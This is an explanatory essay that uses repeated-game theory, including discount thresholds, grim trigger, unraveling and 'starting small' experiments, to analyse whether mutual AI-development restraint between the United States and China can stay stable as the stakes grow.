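# Repeated games with growing stakes and the stability of mutual AI restraint

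## Mutual restraint and the theory of repeated games

Mutual AI restraint is an arrangement between rival states in which each forgoes AI development it could carry out, on the understanding that the other does the same. Game theorists usually study how durable such arrangements are by modeling them as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions.

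A state can restrain its AI development by pausing, slowing or capping it. A state that pauses stops training more capable systems for a time. A state that slows continues but spends longer on testing and safeguards before each step. A cap sets a limit, for example on the computing power that may be used to train one system, and allows everything below it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced their own slowdowns in September 2026. Those were decisions by companies, not states, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in the same announcement that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead.

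No court could hold the United States and China to an agreement on AI restraint. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and either country could veto enforcement of its judgments in the United Nations Security Council. Any agreement between them would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would keep it out of its own interest. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but they have not agreed to any limits on development.

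### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose that two states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, either to restrain themselves or to race. Four letters stand for what a state can get:

- T, if it races while the other holds back
- R, if both hold back
- P, if both race
- S, if it holds back while the other races

The letters stand for numbers that measure how much a government values each outcome, all things considered. These numbers are not sums of money, and their scale is arbitrary.

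In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The online textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives the matrix below. Each cell shows the row state's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival restrains, a government gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Each government therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The temptation, G = T − R = 5 − 3 = 2, is what a government gains in the current round by racing while its rival restrains. The cooperation surplus, L = R − P = 3 − 1 = 2, is what it gains per round from mutual restraint compared with a mutual race.

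Changing only T, from 5 to 2, turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now restraint is the best reply to restraint, because 3 beats 2, and racing is still the best reply to racing. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Neither government can be quite sure that its rival will hold back. If a government puts the chance of its rival's restraint at q, its average payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only when q is above one half, so two governments that both prefer mutual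 restraint, and know it, may still race out of mistrust.

Which of the two games describes AI is disputed, and the answer may depend on how large the prize is. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), have since applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to limiting risk. Either game can result, depending on how the advantage of reaching AGI first compares with the danger that haste poses to both countries. Both countries keep developing AI at the baseline pace, so it represents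 slowing down rather than pausing.

### Discounting and the threat of retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise of restraint is worth little. Repetition helps because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Game theorists use the term "stage game" for the single round that the players repeat. For AI, a natural way to define a round is the time one side can race before the other notices and responds.

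The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a threat of later punishment matters today. A payoff one round away is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds away by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away keeps about 35% of its value. With δ = 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%. A government may have a low δ because it is impatient (an election is near, say) or because it doubts that the game will last long, and both reasons enter the calculation in the same way.

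The simplest threat is grim trigger. A state that plays it restrains itself until the other side races once, and from then on races for ever. Suppose that both states play grim trigger and one of them considers cheating. It would gain G in the current round. From the next round on, it would lose L in every round, and the present value of that loss is

δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay as long as the temptation is no larger than this discounted loss:

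G ≤ δL / (1 − δ).

This is the incentive condition in its plainest form, with no penalty for cheating beyond the lost cooperation. Putting back G = T − R and L = R − P and solving for δ gives the textbook threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The table below shows the two sides of the condition at several discount factors.

| δ | Gain from cheating now | Discounted future loss | Does restraint hold? |
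|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.86 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Just |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | Yes |

S does not appear in the formula because a player who cheats under grim trigger never holds back while the other side races, and so never receives S. The victim receives it once, but that loss does not affect the cheat's calculation. The absolute size of the payoffs does not matter either, because the threshold equals G / (G + L), which depends only on the ratio of G to L. An exercise in *Repeated Games* with T = 8, R = 5 and P = 2 has a temptation of 3 and a surplus of 3, so the threshold is again 0.5.

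A threat deters only if the side that makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. Grim trigger meets this condition in a prisoner's dilemma. Once each side expects the other to race forever, racing is its own best reply, so carrying out the punishment is in its interest. A pair of strategies with this property is called a perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including one that contains cheating. Grim trigger is also the harshest punishment possible in this game, because a state can always secure at least 1 per round by racing, and grim trigger leaves the cheat with exactly that. So if δ is below 0.5, no other strategy could keep both sides at restraint in every round unless something outside the game changed the payoffs.

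The drawback of this harshness is that one false alarm ends restraint permanently. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a state restrains itself in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. A state that cheats can therefore restore mutual restraint after one round of retaliation. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

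That leniency raises the discount factor that restraint requires. Against a tit-for-tat player, a state can race once and collect T, restrain itself in the next round while the other retaliates and collect S, and then return to R for good. Restraint does at least as well as this plan only if R + δR ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3 with the payoffs above. At δ = 0.6, the plan is worth 5 over the first two rounds and restraint is worth 4.8, so tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating that grim trigger would have prevented.

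Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. If both sides follow it strictly after a single lapse, they take turns racing, and in each round the side that races gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tit-for-tat deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3, but a victim with δ above 2/3 would rather overlook the offence than start that cycle. The strategy therefore both deters cheating and gives the victim enough reason to retaliate only when δ is exactly 2/3. Real governments would presumably look for something between the two strategies, with a punishment that lasts long enough to hurt but eventually ends.

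### What the folk theorem establishes

Grim trigger is one example of a more general result, called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before it was published. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version that covers impatient players and credible threats. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. In a two-player game with no end, any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, can be achieved in a perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

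In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1. Mutual restraint gives each state 3, which is well above this, but many less attractive arrangements also exceed it. Suppose that one state always restrains itself, while the other restrains itself in odd rounds and races in even ones. The first state averages about 1.5 and the second about 4. Since 1.5 is still better than 1, sufficiently patient governments could sustain even this unequal arrangement, because each would fear a worse outcome if it deviated. Mutual racing in every round is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor.

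This abundance limits the theorem's use in predicting events. Rasmusen (1992) sums it up as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, so the theorem rules out very little. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* is harsher, describing the "perverse unimportance of repetition" in the prisoner's dilemma and rejecting even endless repetition as a satisfactory way out. That seems too strong as a judgment on whether restraint is possible at all, because it plainly is above the threshold, but it is a fair warning against predicting restraint from patience alone. Patience makes restraint possible, but whether two governments achieve it depends on matters outside the theorem, such as what each expects of the other and whether they have agreed on what counts as racing. A negotiated agreement could help even without a court to enforce it, by specifying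 which of the many equilibria both sides are supposed to be in.

The theory is more reliable when it rules outcomes out. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which, for any discount factor δ below one half, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. When δ equals one half, there are many other equilibria, including grim trigger.

### Why a known last round destroys cooperation

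All of this requires that the players cannot foresee a last round. Suppose both governments know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten there are no later rounds to protect, so both race, as they would in a single game. In round nine, a threat to race in round ten deters neither side, since both will race then anyway, so both race in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each side therefore gets 1 in every round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

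This backward spread of defection is called unraveling. It occurs however patient the players are, because the argument does not depend on the discount factor δ, and it occurs in a game of a thousand rounds just as in a game of ten. Play unravels because both sides know which round is the last. If they know only that each round might be the last, they always have some future payoff to lose, and the probability of continuing becomes part of δ.

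The argument is logically valid but describes people's behaviour less reliably. Fudenberg and Maskin note that both anecdotes and experiments suggest cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation, which they take from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, is that players are never entirely certain about each other. If there is even a small chance that a rival honours restraint for its own sake, a player can benefit from keeping up a reputation for doing the same, at least until the end is close. The argument also depends on the stage game. In a stag hunt, restraint is an equilibrium even in the final round, so a known end date need not cause cooperation to unravel.

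In the case of AI, nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues assume that the game ends when AGI arrives, which could happen in any round, so the ten-round argument does not directly apply.

The threshold of 0.5 also assumes that every round has the same payoffs T, R, P and S and the same endless future after it. A state with no reason to cheat in the first round would therefore have none in the fiftieth, so the derivation had to compare the gain from cheating with the future loss only once. But AI's value changes from year to year. If the gain from racing and the loss from a broken bargain both grow, will two states with good reason to hold back today still have it later?

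## When growing stakes help restraint and when they undermine it

Mutual restraint can survive rising stakes. Higher stakes increase the gain from cheating, but they may also increase the value of the bargain that cheating destroys, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Comparing them requires an incentive condition whose payoffs are specified by date.

Let G_t be the temptation in round t, and L_(t+s) the cooperation surplus s rounds later. A state that cheats in round t against a grim-trigger player collects G_t at once and then loses the surplus of every later round. Restraint therefore holds in round t if

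G_t ≤ δL_(t+1) + δ²L_(t+2) + δ³L_(t+3) + …

or, in compact notation, G_t ≤ Σ δ^s L_(t+s), summed over all s ≥ 1.

This is the earlier condition, G ≤ δL / (1 − δ), when payoffs are constant. If payoffs change, each round has its own condition, so a bargain may satisfy the condition for the first round but violate the one for the twentieth.

The simplest kind of change is growth at a steady rate. Suppose that the temptation starts at G0 and grows by a factor a each round, while the surplus starts at L0 and grows by a factor b. A factor of 1.2 means growth of 20% per round. If the first round counts as round 0, then G_t = G0·a^t and L_t = L0·b^t, and the dated condition becomes

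G0·a^t ≤ L0·b^t · δb / (1 − δb).

This formula holds only if δb is below 1. Otherwise the surpluses would grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks them, so their discounted sum would be infinite and no gain from cheating could outweigh it. Growth that fast cannot plausibly continue forever.

### When temptation and surplus grow at the same rate

If a = b, the growth terms on the two sides cancel and leave

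G0 ≤ L0 · δb / (1 − δb).

The condition does not depend on the round number t, so a bargain that holds in the first round also holds in every later one, even if the stakes are a thousand times larger.

The condition is the same as for constant payoffs, but with δb in place of δ, so δb is the effective discount factor. In a growing game b is above 1, so growth acts like extra patience and makes restraint easier. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the threshold was 0.5. If all the payoffs grow by 20% a round, 1.2δ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.42. A government with δ = 0.45 would cheat in the constant game, because it would gain 2 now and lose 1.64 later. In the growing game the later loss is 2.35, so it holds back.

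Stakes that grow forever help restraint, even though the prize for cheating also grows every year. A cheat collects that prize only once, at its present size, but forfeits the larger surpluses of every later round.

Economists know this result from the study of cartels, in which firms keep prices high by mutual understanding. Undercutting the other firms corresponds to racing, and a price war is the punishment. Capuano finds that growing demand, other things equal, lowers the discount factor firms need to collude. Competition authorities in Europe have nevertheless often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion, and they may be right, because other conditions rarely stay the same when demand grows.

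A growing market attracts newcomers. Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* that the prospect of a newcomer can completely undermine collusion before it arrives, even if the firms could collude perfectly afterward. The existing firms have an extra reason to cheat, because cheating and the price war that follows delay the newcomer's entry. In AI, the newcomer would be a third state drawn to advanced development by its growing value, and the first two states could delay its arrival by racing.

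Growth may also raise the payoff from punishment, which makes the surplus smaller than it would otherwise be. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* gives an example from industry. Firms with little production capacity earn more in a price war when demand rises, so the loss from cheating can shrink even as collusive profits grow. Similarly, if the value of mutual AI restraint rises from 3 to 4 while the value of a mutual race rises from 1 to 3, both governments are better off under restraint than before, but the surplus that deters cheating falls from 2 to 1.

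### When temptation grows faster

It is easy to imagine a growing faster than b. Perhaps the main benefits of mutual restraint are fewer accidents and lower spending, which stay roughly constant, while a temporary lead in AI becomes more valuable as AI takes over more economic and military work. Dividing both sides of the dated condition by G0·b^t gives

(a/b)^t ≤ (L0/G0) · δb / (1 − δb).

The left side now grows without limit and the right side stays where it is. Even a bargain that is comfortably stable at the start must therefore fail at some point. Taking logarithms gives the date:

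t* = ln[(L0/G0) · δb / (1 − δb)] / ln(a/b).

The condition holds in every round up to t* and fails in every round after it.

With G0 = L0 = 1, δ = 0.9, a = 1.2 and b = 1, the temptation grows by 20% a round and the surplus stays constant. The discounted future loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in every round. The temptation starts at 1, reaches 8.92 in round 12 and exceeds the loss in round 13, at 10.70. This matches the formula, which gives t* = ln 9 / ln 1.2 = 12.05. The table below shows how far t* moves when one number changes and the rest stay fixed.

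| Case | t* | First round in which the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12.05 | 13 |
| Surplus twice as large (L0 = 2) | 15.9 | 16 |
| More patience (δ = 0.95) | 16.1 | 17 |
| Much more patience (δ = 0.99) | 25.2 | 26 |
| Surplus grows by 5% a round (b = 1.05) | 21.3 | 22 |
| Temptation grows by 10% a round (a = 1.1) | 23.1 | 24 |

Doubling the surplus once postpones the failure by only ln 2 / ln(a/b) rounds, which is 3.8 here, the time the temptation takes to double. Modest changes in the growth rates help much more. If the surplus grows by just 5% a round, the failure comes nine rounds later, and halving the growth rate of the temptation delays it by eleven. Great patience also helps, but a government would struggle to be patient enough for a δ of 0.99.

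If a round lasts three months, growth of 20% a round roughly doubles the temptation every year. The condition in the base case then fails after a little over three years, and doubling the surplus delays that failure by less than a year.

Restraint would probably fail even before t*. The calculation of t* treats restraint as lasting forever in every round, but governments that foresee the failure have less to lose by defecting in the rounds before it.

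If b is larger than a, the condition instead becomes easier to meet each round, so a bargain that is too weak to hold today may hold later.

### Stakes that rise and fall

Steady growth is a simplifying assumption, and the value of AI may well come in jumps. The classic study of uneven stakes is Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) (a supergame is a repeated game). It models a cartel whose demand varies unpredictably from round to round. All the firms see current demand before they set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market for that round, so its gain from cheating depends on current demand. The punishment is an endless price war, and its cost depends on average future demand. Because demand in one round does not predict demand in the next, the temptation to cheat varies while the punishment stays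 the same.

In a strong enough boom, a firm gains more by cheating on the full cartel price than it loses from the punishment. The firms then do best by lowering their price until cheating is no longer profitable. If they can choose only between the cartel price and full competition, cooperation stops until the boom ends.

Suppose that temptation and surplus are both 1.5 in a high round and both 0.5 in a low one, and that each round is equally likely to be high or low. In a high round, the surplus that a state expects in later rounds averages only 1, so restraint requires 1.5 ≤ δ / (1 − δ), or a δ of at least 0.6. If the stakes had instead risen to 1.5 permanently, the future loss would have risen in proportion, and the threshold would have stayed at 0.5. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when states expect the high stakes to be temporary.

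The evidence comes from industry. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner go through several cases:

- Railroads between Chicago and New York fought their worst price wars of 1880–86 in 1881, 1884 and 1885. In those years they carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat, against 2.2 to 4.1 million in the other four.
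- American car makers' prices fit a model of competition in the boom year of 1955, when output climbed by 45%, and a model of collusion in 1954 and 1956.
- Real cement prices tended to fall when the American economy grew faster, although cement makers had a reputation for price wars in recessions.

Three industries chosen to illustrate a theory provide only a weak test of it. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which uses data on a wider set of American manufacturing industries, found little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices in high-margin industries were more likely to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

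The model's main limitation for a question about growth is that demand does not trend up or down. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) let firms expect demand to rise for a while and then fall. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest to sustain in a recession because firms that expect demand to shrink have little future profit to lose in a price war. At the same level of demand, prices are therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

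If the temptation equals the surplus today and two governments expect both amounts to grow by 10% a round, the growth formula gives a minimum δ of 0.45 for them to hold back. If they expect both amounts to shrink by 10% a round, the minimum is 0.56.

Whether a government is better off cheating therefore depends on how today's temptation compares with what it expects to lose later. A government that expects AI to become steadily more valuable for decades, and whose rival can still punish it, has a lot to lose by breaking a bargain now. If the same government came to believe that the next two years matter most and that later gains will be modest, it would be at a peak, where the temptation is large and there is little future cooperation left to lose. Two governments could agree on what AI is worth today and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to cheat, because they expect its value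 to change differently.

### Relationships that start small

People who do not yet trust each other often begin with small stakes and raise them later. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) gives the example of wary countries that start with cultural exchanges, move on to diplomatic and economic ties, and only then negotiate military treaties. If this works, growing stakes might help stabilize mutual AI restraint.

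The theory owes much to the economist Joel Watson, whose *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time without knowing whether the other can be trusted. A "good" partner is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, while a "bad" one will eventually betray. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) shows that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if they can start with low enough stakes. Any betrayal by a bad partner then tends to come early, when it does little harm.

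The stakes cannot rise too quickly, though, because a bad partner would then cooperate for the time being and betray when the prize was larger. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, make this trade-off precise in a one-sided version. Each round, one player sets the stakes at a level α between 0 and 1. The other either cooperates, which pays it α, or betrays, which pays it αx and ends the relationship. Only the second player knows its own x. It is indifferent between betraying in round k and betraying one round later when

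α_k·x = α_k + δ·α_(k+1)·x.

The left side is the payoff from betraying now, and the right side is the payoff from one more round of cooperation plus the discounted payoff from betraying next time. Rearranging shows that the player will wait if the stakes are about to grow by a factor of more than (x − 1)/(δx).

In one of Hua and Watson's numerical examples, the discount factor δ is about 0.905 and the bad types' gain from betrayal, x, ranges from roughly 11.5 to 30. The type with the most to gain prefers to delay betrayal for another round if the stakes grow faster than a speed limit of 6.8% a round. For the type with the least to gain, the limit is only 0.9%.

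Andreoni and Samuelson tested the idea of starting small on 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 games of a two-round prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. In each round a player could either take x points or give the partner 3x. The payoffs were therefore T = 4x, R = 3x, P = x and S = 0, with a temptation of x and a surplus of 2x. The values of x in the two rounds always added up to 10, so the two players together could earn between 20 and 60 points per game. A computer chose the split at random, and the table gives the results for some of the splits.

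| Share of stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint earnings were highest when the stakes were larger in the second round than in the first, but not overwhelmingly larger. In a curve fitted to all the games, joint earnings peak when round two has 65% of the total stakes, nearly twice as much as round one.

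Andreoni and Samuelson's explanation is that many people like to cooperate as long as the other person is likely to do the same. A small first round lets them show this while risking little, and a large second round gives them a reason to. But if almost everything is at stake in the second round, people who intend to defect can easily imitate them in the first, because they give up so little by cooperating.

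Many players seem to have imitated cooperative ones in the first round. Both players cooperated in round one in 232 of the games with something at stake in both rounds, but only 26 of those pairs (11%) cooperated again in round two. This is a harsh test, because players knew the second round was the last, and purely selfish players would never cooperate in a known last round. Still, starting small produced a lot of early cooperation but fairly little when the stakes were high.

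In a follow-up, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players choose the split themselves. Each partner proposed a split, and a computer picked one of the two. In the 20-game sessions, with 44 students, the share of players who put most of the stakes in round two rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In a 40-game session with 22 students, it rose from 45% to 64%. The best split was almost the same as before.

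Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 10% more than pairs in the original experiment. Better splits explain part of this. But among pairs with a nearly even split, with 40% to 60% of the stakes in round two, those whose split a player had proposed earned about 19% more than those whose split the computer had imposed. A sensible proposal may have signalled good intentions, or the people who made such proposals may have been more cooperative. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations.

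### When nobody chooses the pace

*Starting Small* (2016), a working-paper version of the follow-up, distinguishes two reasons why rising stakes helped in these studies. In Watson's long relationships, rising stakes increase the effective discount factor, as proportional growth does in the formula above. In the two-round experiments, discounting hardly matters, and the benefit comes from what the players learn about each other in round one.

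Neither reason carries over easily to AI. In the experiments, temptation and surplus grew at the same rate because both were multiples of x. This is the favourable case, a = b, so the results don't show what happens when the temptation grows faster. The experimenters also fixed the total at 10, so a larger second round always meant a smaller first one. Growth in AI's value does not reduce the initial stakes in this way.

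More importantly, the partners in Watson's model control how fast the stakes grow. They can keep the stakes low until they have learned enough about each other, raise them slowly, and stop. Two states can decide what an agreement covers, but they have much less control over how valuable a secret lead in AI would be next year.

If the stakes grow too fast, early restraint is much weaker evidence of a government's intentions. With a discount factor of δ = 0.905, growth of 20% a round is above the speed limit for every bad type in Hua and Watson's model, however large its gain from betrayal. The next round's prize, even after discounting, is worth about 1.09 times the present one. A government that intended to cheat would therefore prefer to wait, as long as it trusted its rival not to move first, and in the meantime its record would look just like that of a government that meant to keep its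 word. Early rounds could still expose a very impatient government, because with δ = 0.5 the next round's prize is worth only 0.6 times the present one, so there is little reason to wait.

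## Whether restraint ends at once or declines by degrees

In the base case above, the temptation grows by 20% a round and first exceeds the discounted future loss in round 13. Both governments can work this out in advance. Their response depends largely on whether they can relax restraint gradually or must either keep it or drop it entirely.

### How a failure in round 13 reaches round 0

Suppose that each round is an all-or-nothing prisoner's dilemma. In round 13 the temptation is 10.70 and the loss is at most 9, and the gap widens after that, so both governments race from then on. Because they expect no restraint after round 12, the loss in round 12 is zero rather than 9, and they race in that round too, although the temptation is 8.92. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 0, where the temptation is only 1.

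The table breaks this argument into steps. Each row lists a belief about how long restraint will last and the first round in which a player with that belief would gain by cheating.

| Both governments expect restraint to last | Cheating first pays in |
|---|---|
| Forever | Round 13 |
| Through round 12 | Round 8 |
| Through round 7 | Round 5 |
| Through round 4 | Round 3 |
| Through round 2 | Round 1 |
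| Through round 0 | Round 0 |

If restraint will end after round 12, for example, a government that cheats in round 8 gains 4.30 and loses only 3.10. Round 7 then becomes the last round of restraint, which makes cheating profitable as early as round 5, and so on. At each step, a government has to assume that its rival has already taken the previous one.

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) recounts that John Nash was apparently the first to point out, in private correspondence, that a fixed number of rounds leads to unraveling. The game here has no last round, but it still unravels. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives a similar example in which the payoffs stay constant and the discount factor δ declines towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, and a lone defector gets 5, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.6.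 If δ in round t is ½ + ½·0.99^t, it stays above 0.6 for 160 rounds, but the only equilibrium is defection from the start. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the requirement drops to 0.5. δ always stays above that, so cooperation becomes possible if δ declines slowly enough.

The backward argument leaves out the possibility that the two sides take turns racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms and find such an equilibrium when the value of a firm's turn grows faster than discounting and the risk of disaster reduce it. It is hard to imagine two rival governments agreeing to this, since one would have to hold back while the other built a lead, and then trust it to stop.

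### What can stop the unraveling

Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a stretch of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can survive in the ordinary rounds if the players still have enough to lose in the end-game. In the example above, they have nothing to lose after round 12, because both will race regardless of what happened earlier. Changing any one of four assumptions can give them something to lose, or allow cooperation to survive without it.

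One assumption is that both governments know when restraint will fail. Suppose instead that the temptation stays at 1, but each round carries a 10% chance of a breakthrough that raises it beyond any possible punishment. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the future loss is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. This exceeds the temptation, so restraint holds until the breakthrough happens.

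Uncertainty about the date is not enough by itself to sustain restraint, though. The backward argument still works, starting from round 30, if it is common knowledge that the temptation will overtake the loss by then at the latest. Common knowledge means that both governments know this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proves that even an "exponentially small departure" from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reaches a similar result for players who each privately know a deadline, even when the two deadlines are strongly correlated.

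An experiment suggests that people cooperate in a finite game when its end is not common knowledge. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player learned the true number of rounds and the other received a number five lower. Both knew that the game would end, but many players kept cooperating. Governments' forecasts of AI are private and probably differ by much more, so two states seem unlikely to abandon a bargain purely by reasoning backward from its end.

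Another assumption is that each government is sure what kind of rival it faces. Doubt about this can make a reputation for restraint worth keeping. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that one player sees a small probability p that its opponent can only play tit-for-tat. The number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a p of 10%, their formula confines defection to the last 63 rounds, provided that the players do not settle on an equilibrium that another would improve on. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally and found that it predicted subjects' behavior well.

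The limit of 63 rounds does not guarantee any restraint in a bargain with only thirteen rounds left. The limit is loose, so restraint might still last for much of that time, but the proof also assumes constant payoffs. If the temptation to cheat grows, a reputation for restraint is least valuable in the rounds when the gain from cheating is largest.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a kind of doubt that may fit AI better, in which each side thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint to cheating, perhaps because it fears accidents. If both sides have this doubt, and only then, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect throughout.

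Unraveling also requires that the stage game have only one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for long games with a known end, mainly on the condition that each player has a better and a worse equilibrium in the stage game. The players can then finish with the better one if everyone has behaved and the worse one if somebody has cheated. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but states deal with each other on more than one matter. Suppose they also run a joint incident channel, worth 1 per round to each if both take part and nothing if either stays away. Both taking part and both staying away are equilibria, even after an AI race has begun. A threat to abandon the channel for good adds 9 to the loss from cheating, which is enough to sustain restraint through round 12. The threat's weakness is that both governments would want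 to reopen the channel afterwards.

Finally, the punishment may not depend on future cooperation. If a penalty takes effect within the same round and outweighs what the cheater has gained by then, restraint is the best choice in that round, whatever happens later. This requires fast detection. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues found in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* that cooperation in laboratory games played in almost continuous time was easier to sustain with a fixed end than with a random one, the reverse of what the backward argument would suggest.

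### Restraint that governments can adjust

The choice between restraint and racing need not be all-or-nothing. Let e be the level of restraint, where 0 means racing at full pace and 1 means stopping completely. For low levels of e, suppose that in round t

- the temptation is ½·z·a^t·e²
- the cooperation surplus is b^t·e

where z measures how steeply the temptation rises with the level of restraint.

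The temptation to cheat grows with the square of the level of restraint, e. A government racing at its preferred pace has already sped up until a little more speed would bring almost no net gain. It therefore loses almost nothing by slowing down slightly, but loses progressively more as it slows further. Its rival, however, benefits in proportion to e from the start. If two governments halve the level of restraint, they halve the surplus but cut the temptation to a quarter. Cheating on a mild limit gains little, so even a small future loss can deter it.

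The level e_t is sustainable in round t if

½·z·a^t·e_t² ≤ Σ δ^s·b^(t+s)·e_(t+s), summed over all s ≥ 1.

Now try a level that changes at a steady rate, e_t = e0·(b/a)^t. The left side becomes ½·z·e0²·(b²/a)^t. The right side becomes e0·(b²/a)^t multiplied by the sum x + x² + x³ + …, where x = δb²/a. If x is below 1, this sum is x/(1 − x). The factor (b²/a)^t cancels, and setting the two sides equal gives

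e0 = (2/z) · x/(1 − x).

This is the highest level of restraint that the two governments can sustain. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and δ = 0.9, x is 0.75 and e0 is 6/z. Restraint then shrinks by a sixth each round but never reaches zero. If z is 12, it starts at 50%, drops to 24% by round 4 and is still about 5% in round 13, when all-or-nothing restraint would have failed even without foresight. Both governments foresee the whole decline, but they don't abandon restraint early because in every round, future restraint is worth just enough to deter cheating on the current limit.

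But a slow decline is useful only if the temptation grows slowly. The next table holds δ, b and z fixed and varies only how fast the temptation grows.

| Growth of the temptation per round | Restraint in round 0 | Decline per round | Restraint in round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 9% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 14% | 50% | Below 0.01% |

In the last two cases restraint survives mathematically, but it would make almost no practical difference after a few rounds. But if the surplus grows as fast as the temptation, b/a is 1 and restraint does not decline.

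The same contrast appears in games whose discount factor falls towards zero, which Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) study in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*. As Benoît and Krishna explain, such a game unravels completely if the players have a finite number of actions and the stage game has one equilibrium. If the players can vary their actions continuously and the equilibrium is inefficient, some cooperation survives as long as the discount factor falls "slowly". Even a discount factor that halves every round meets this condition.

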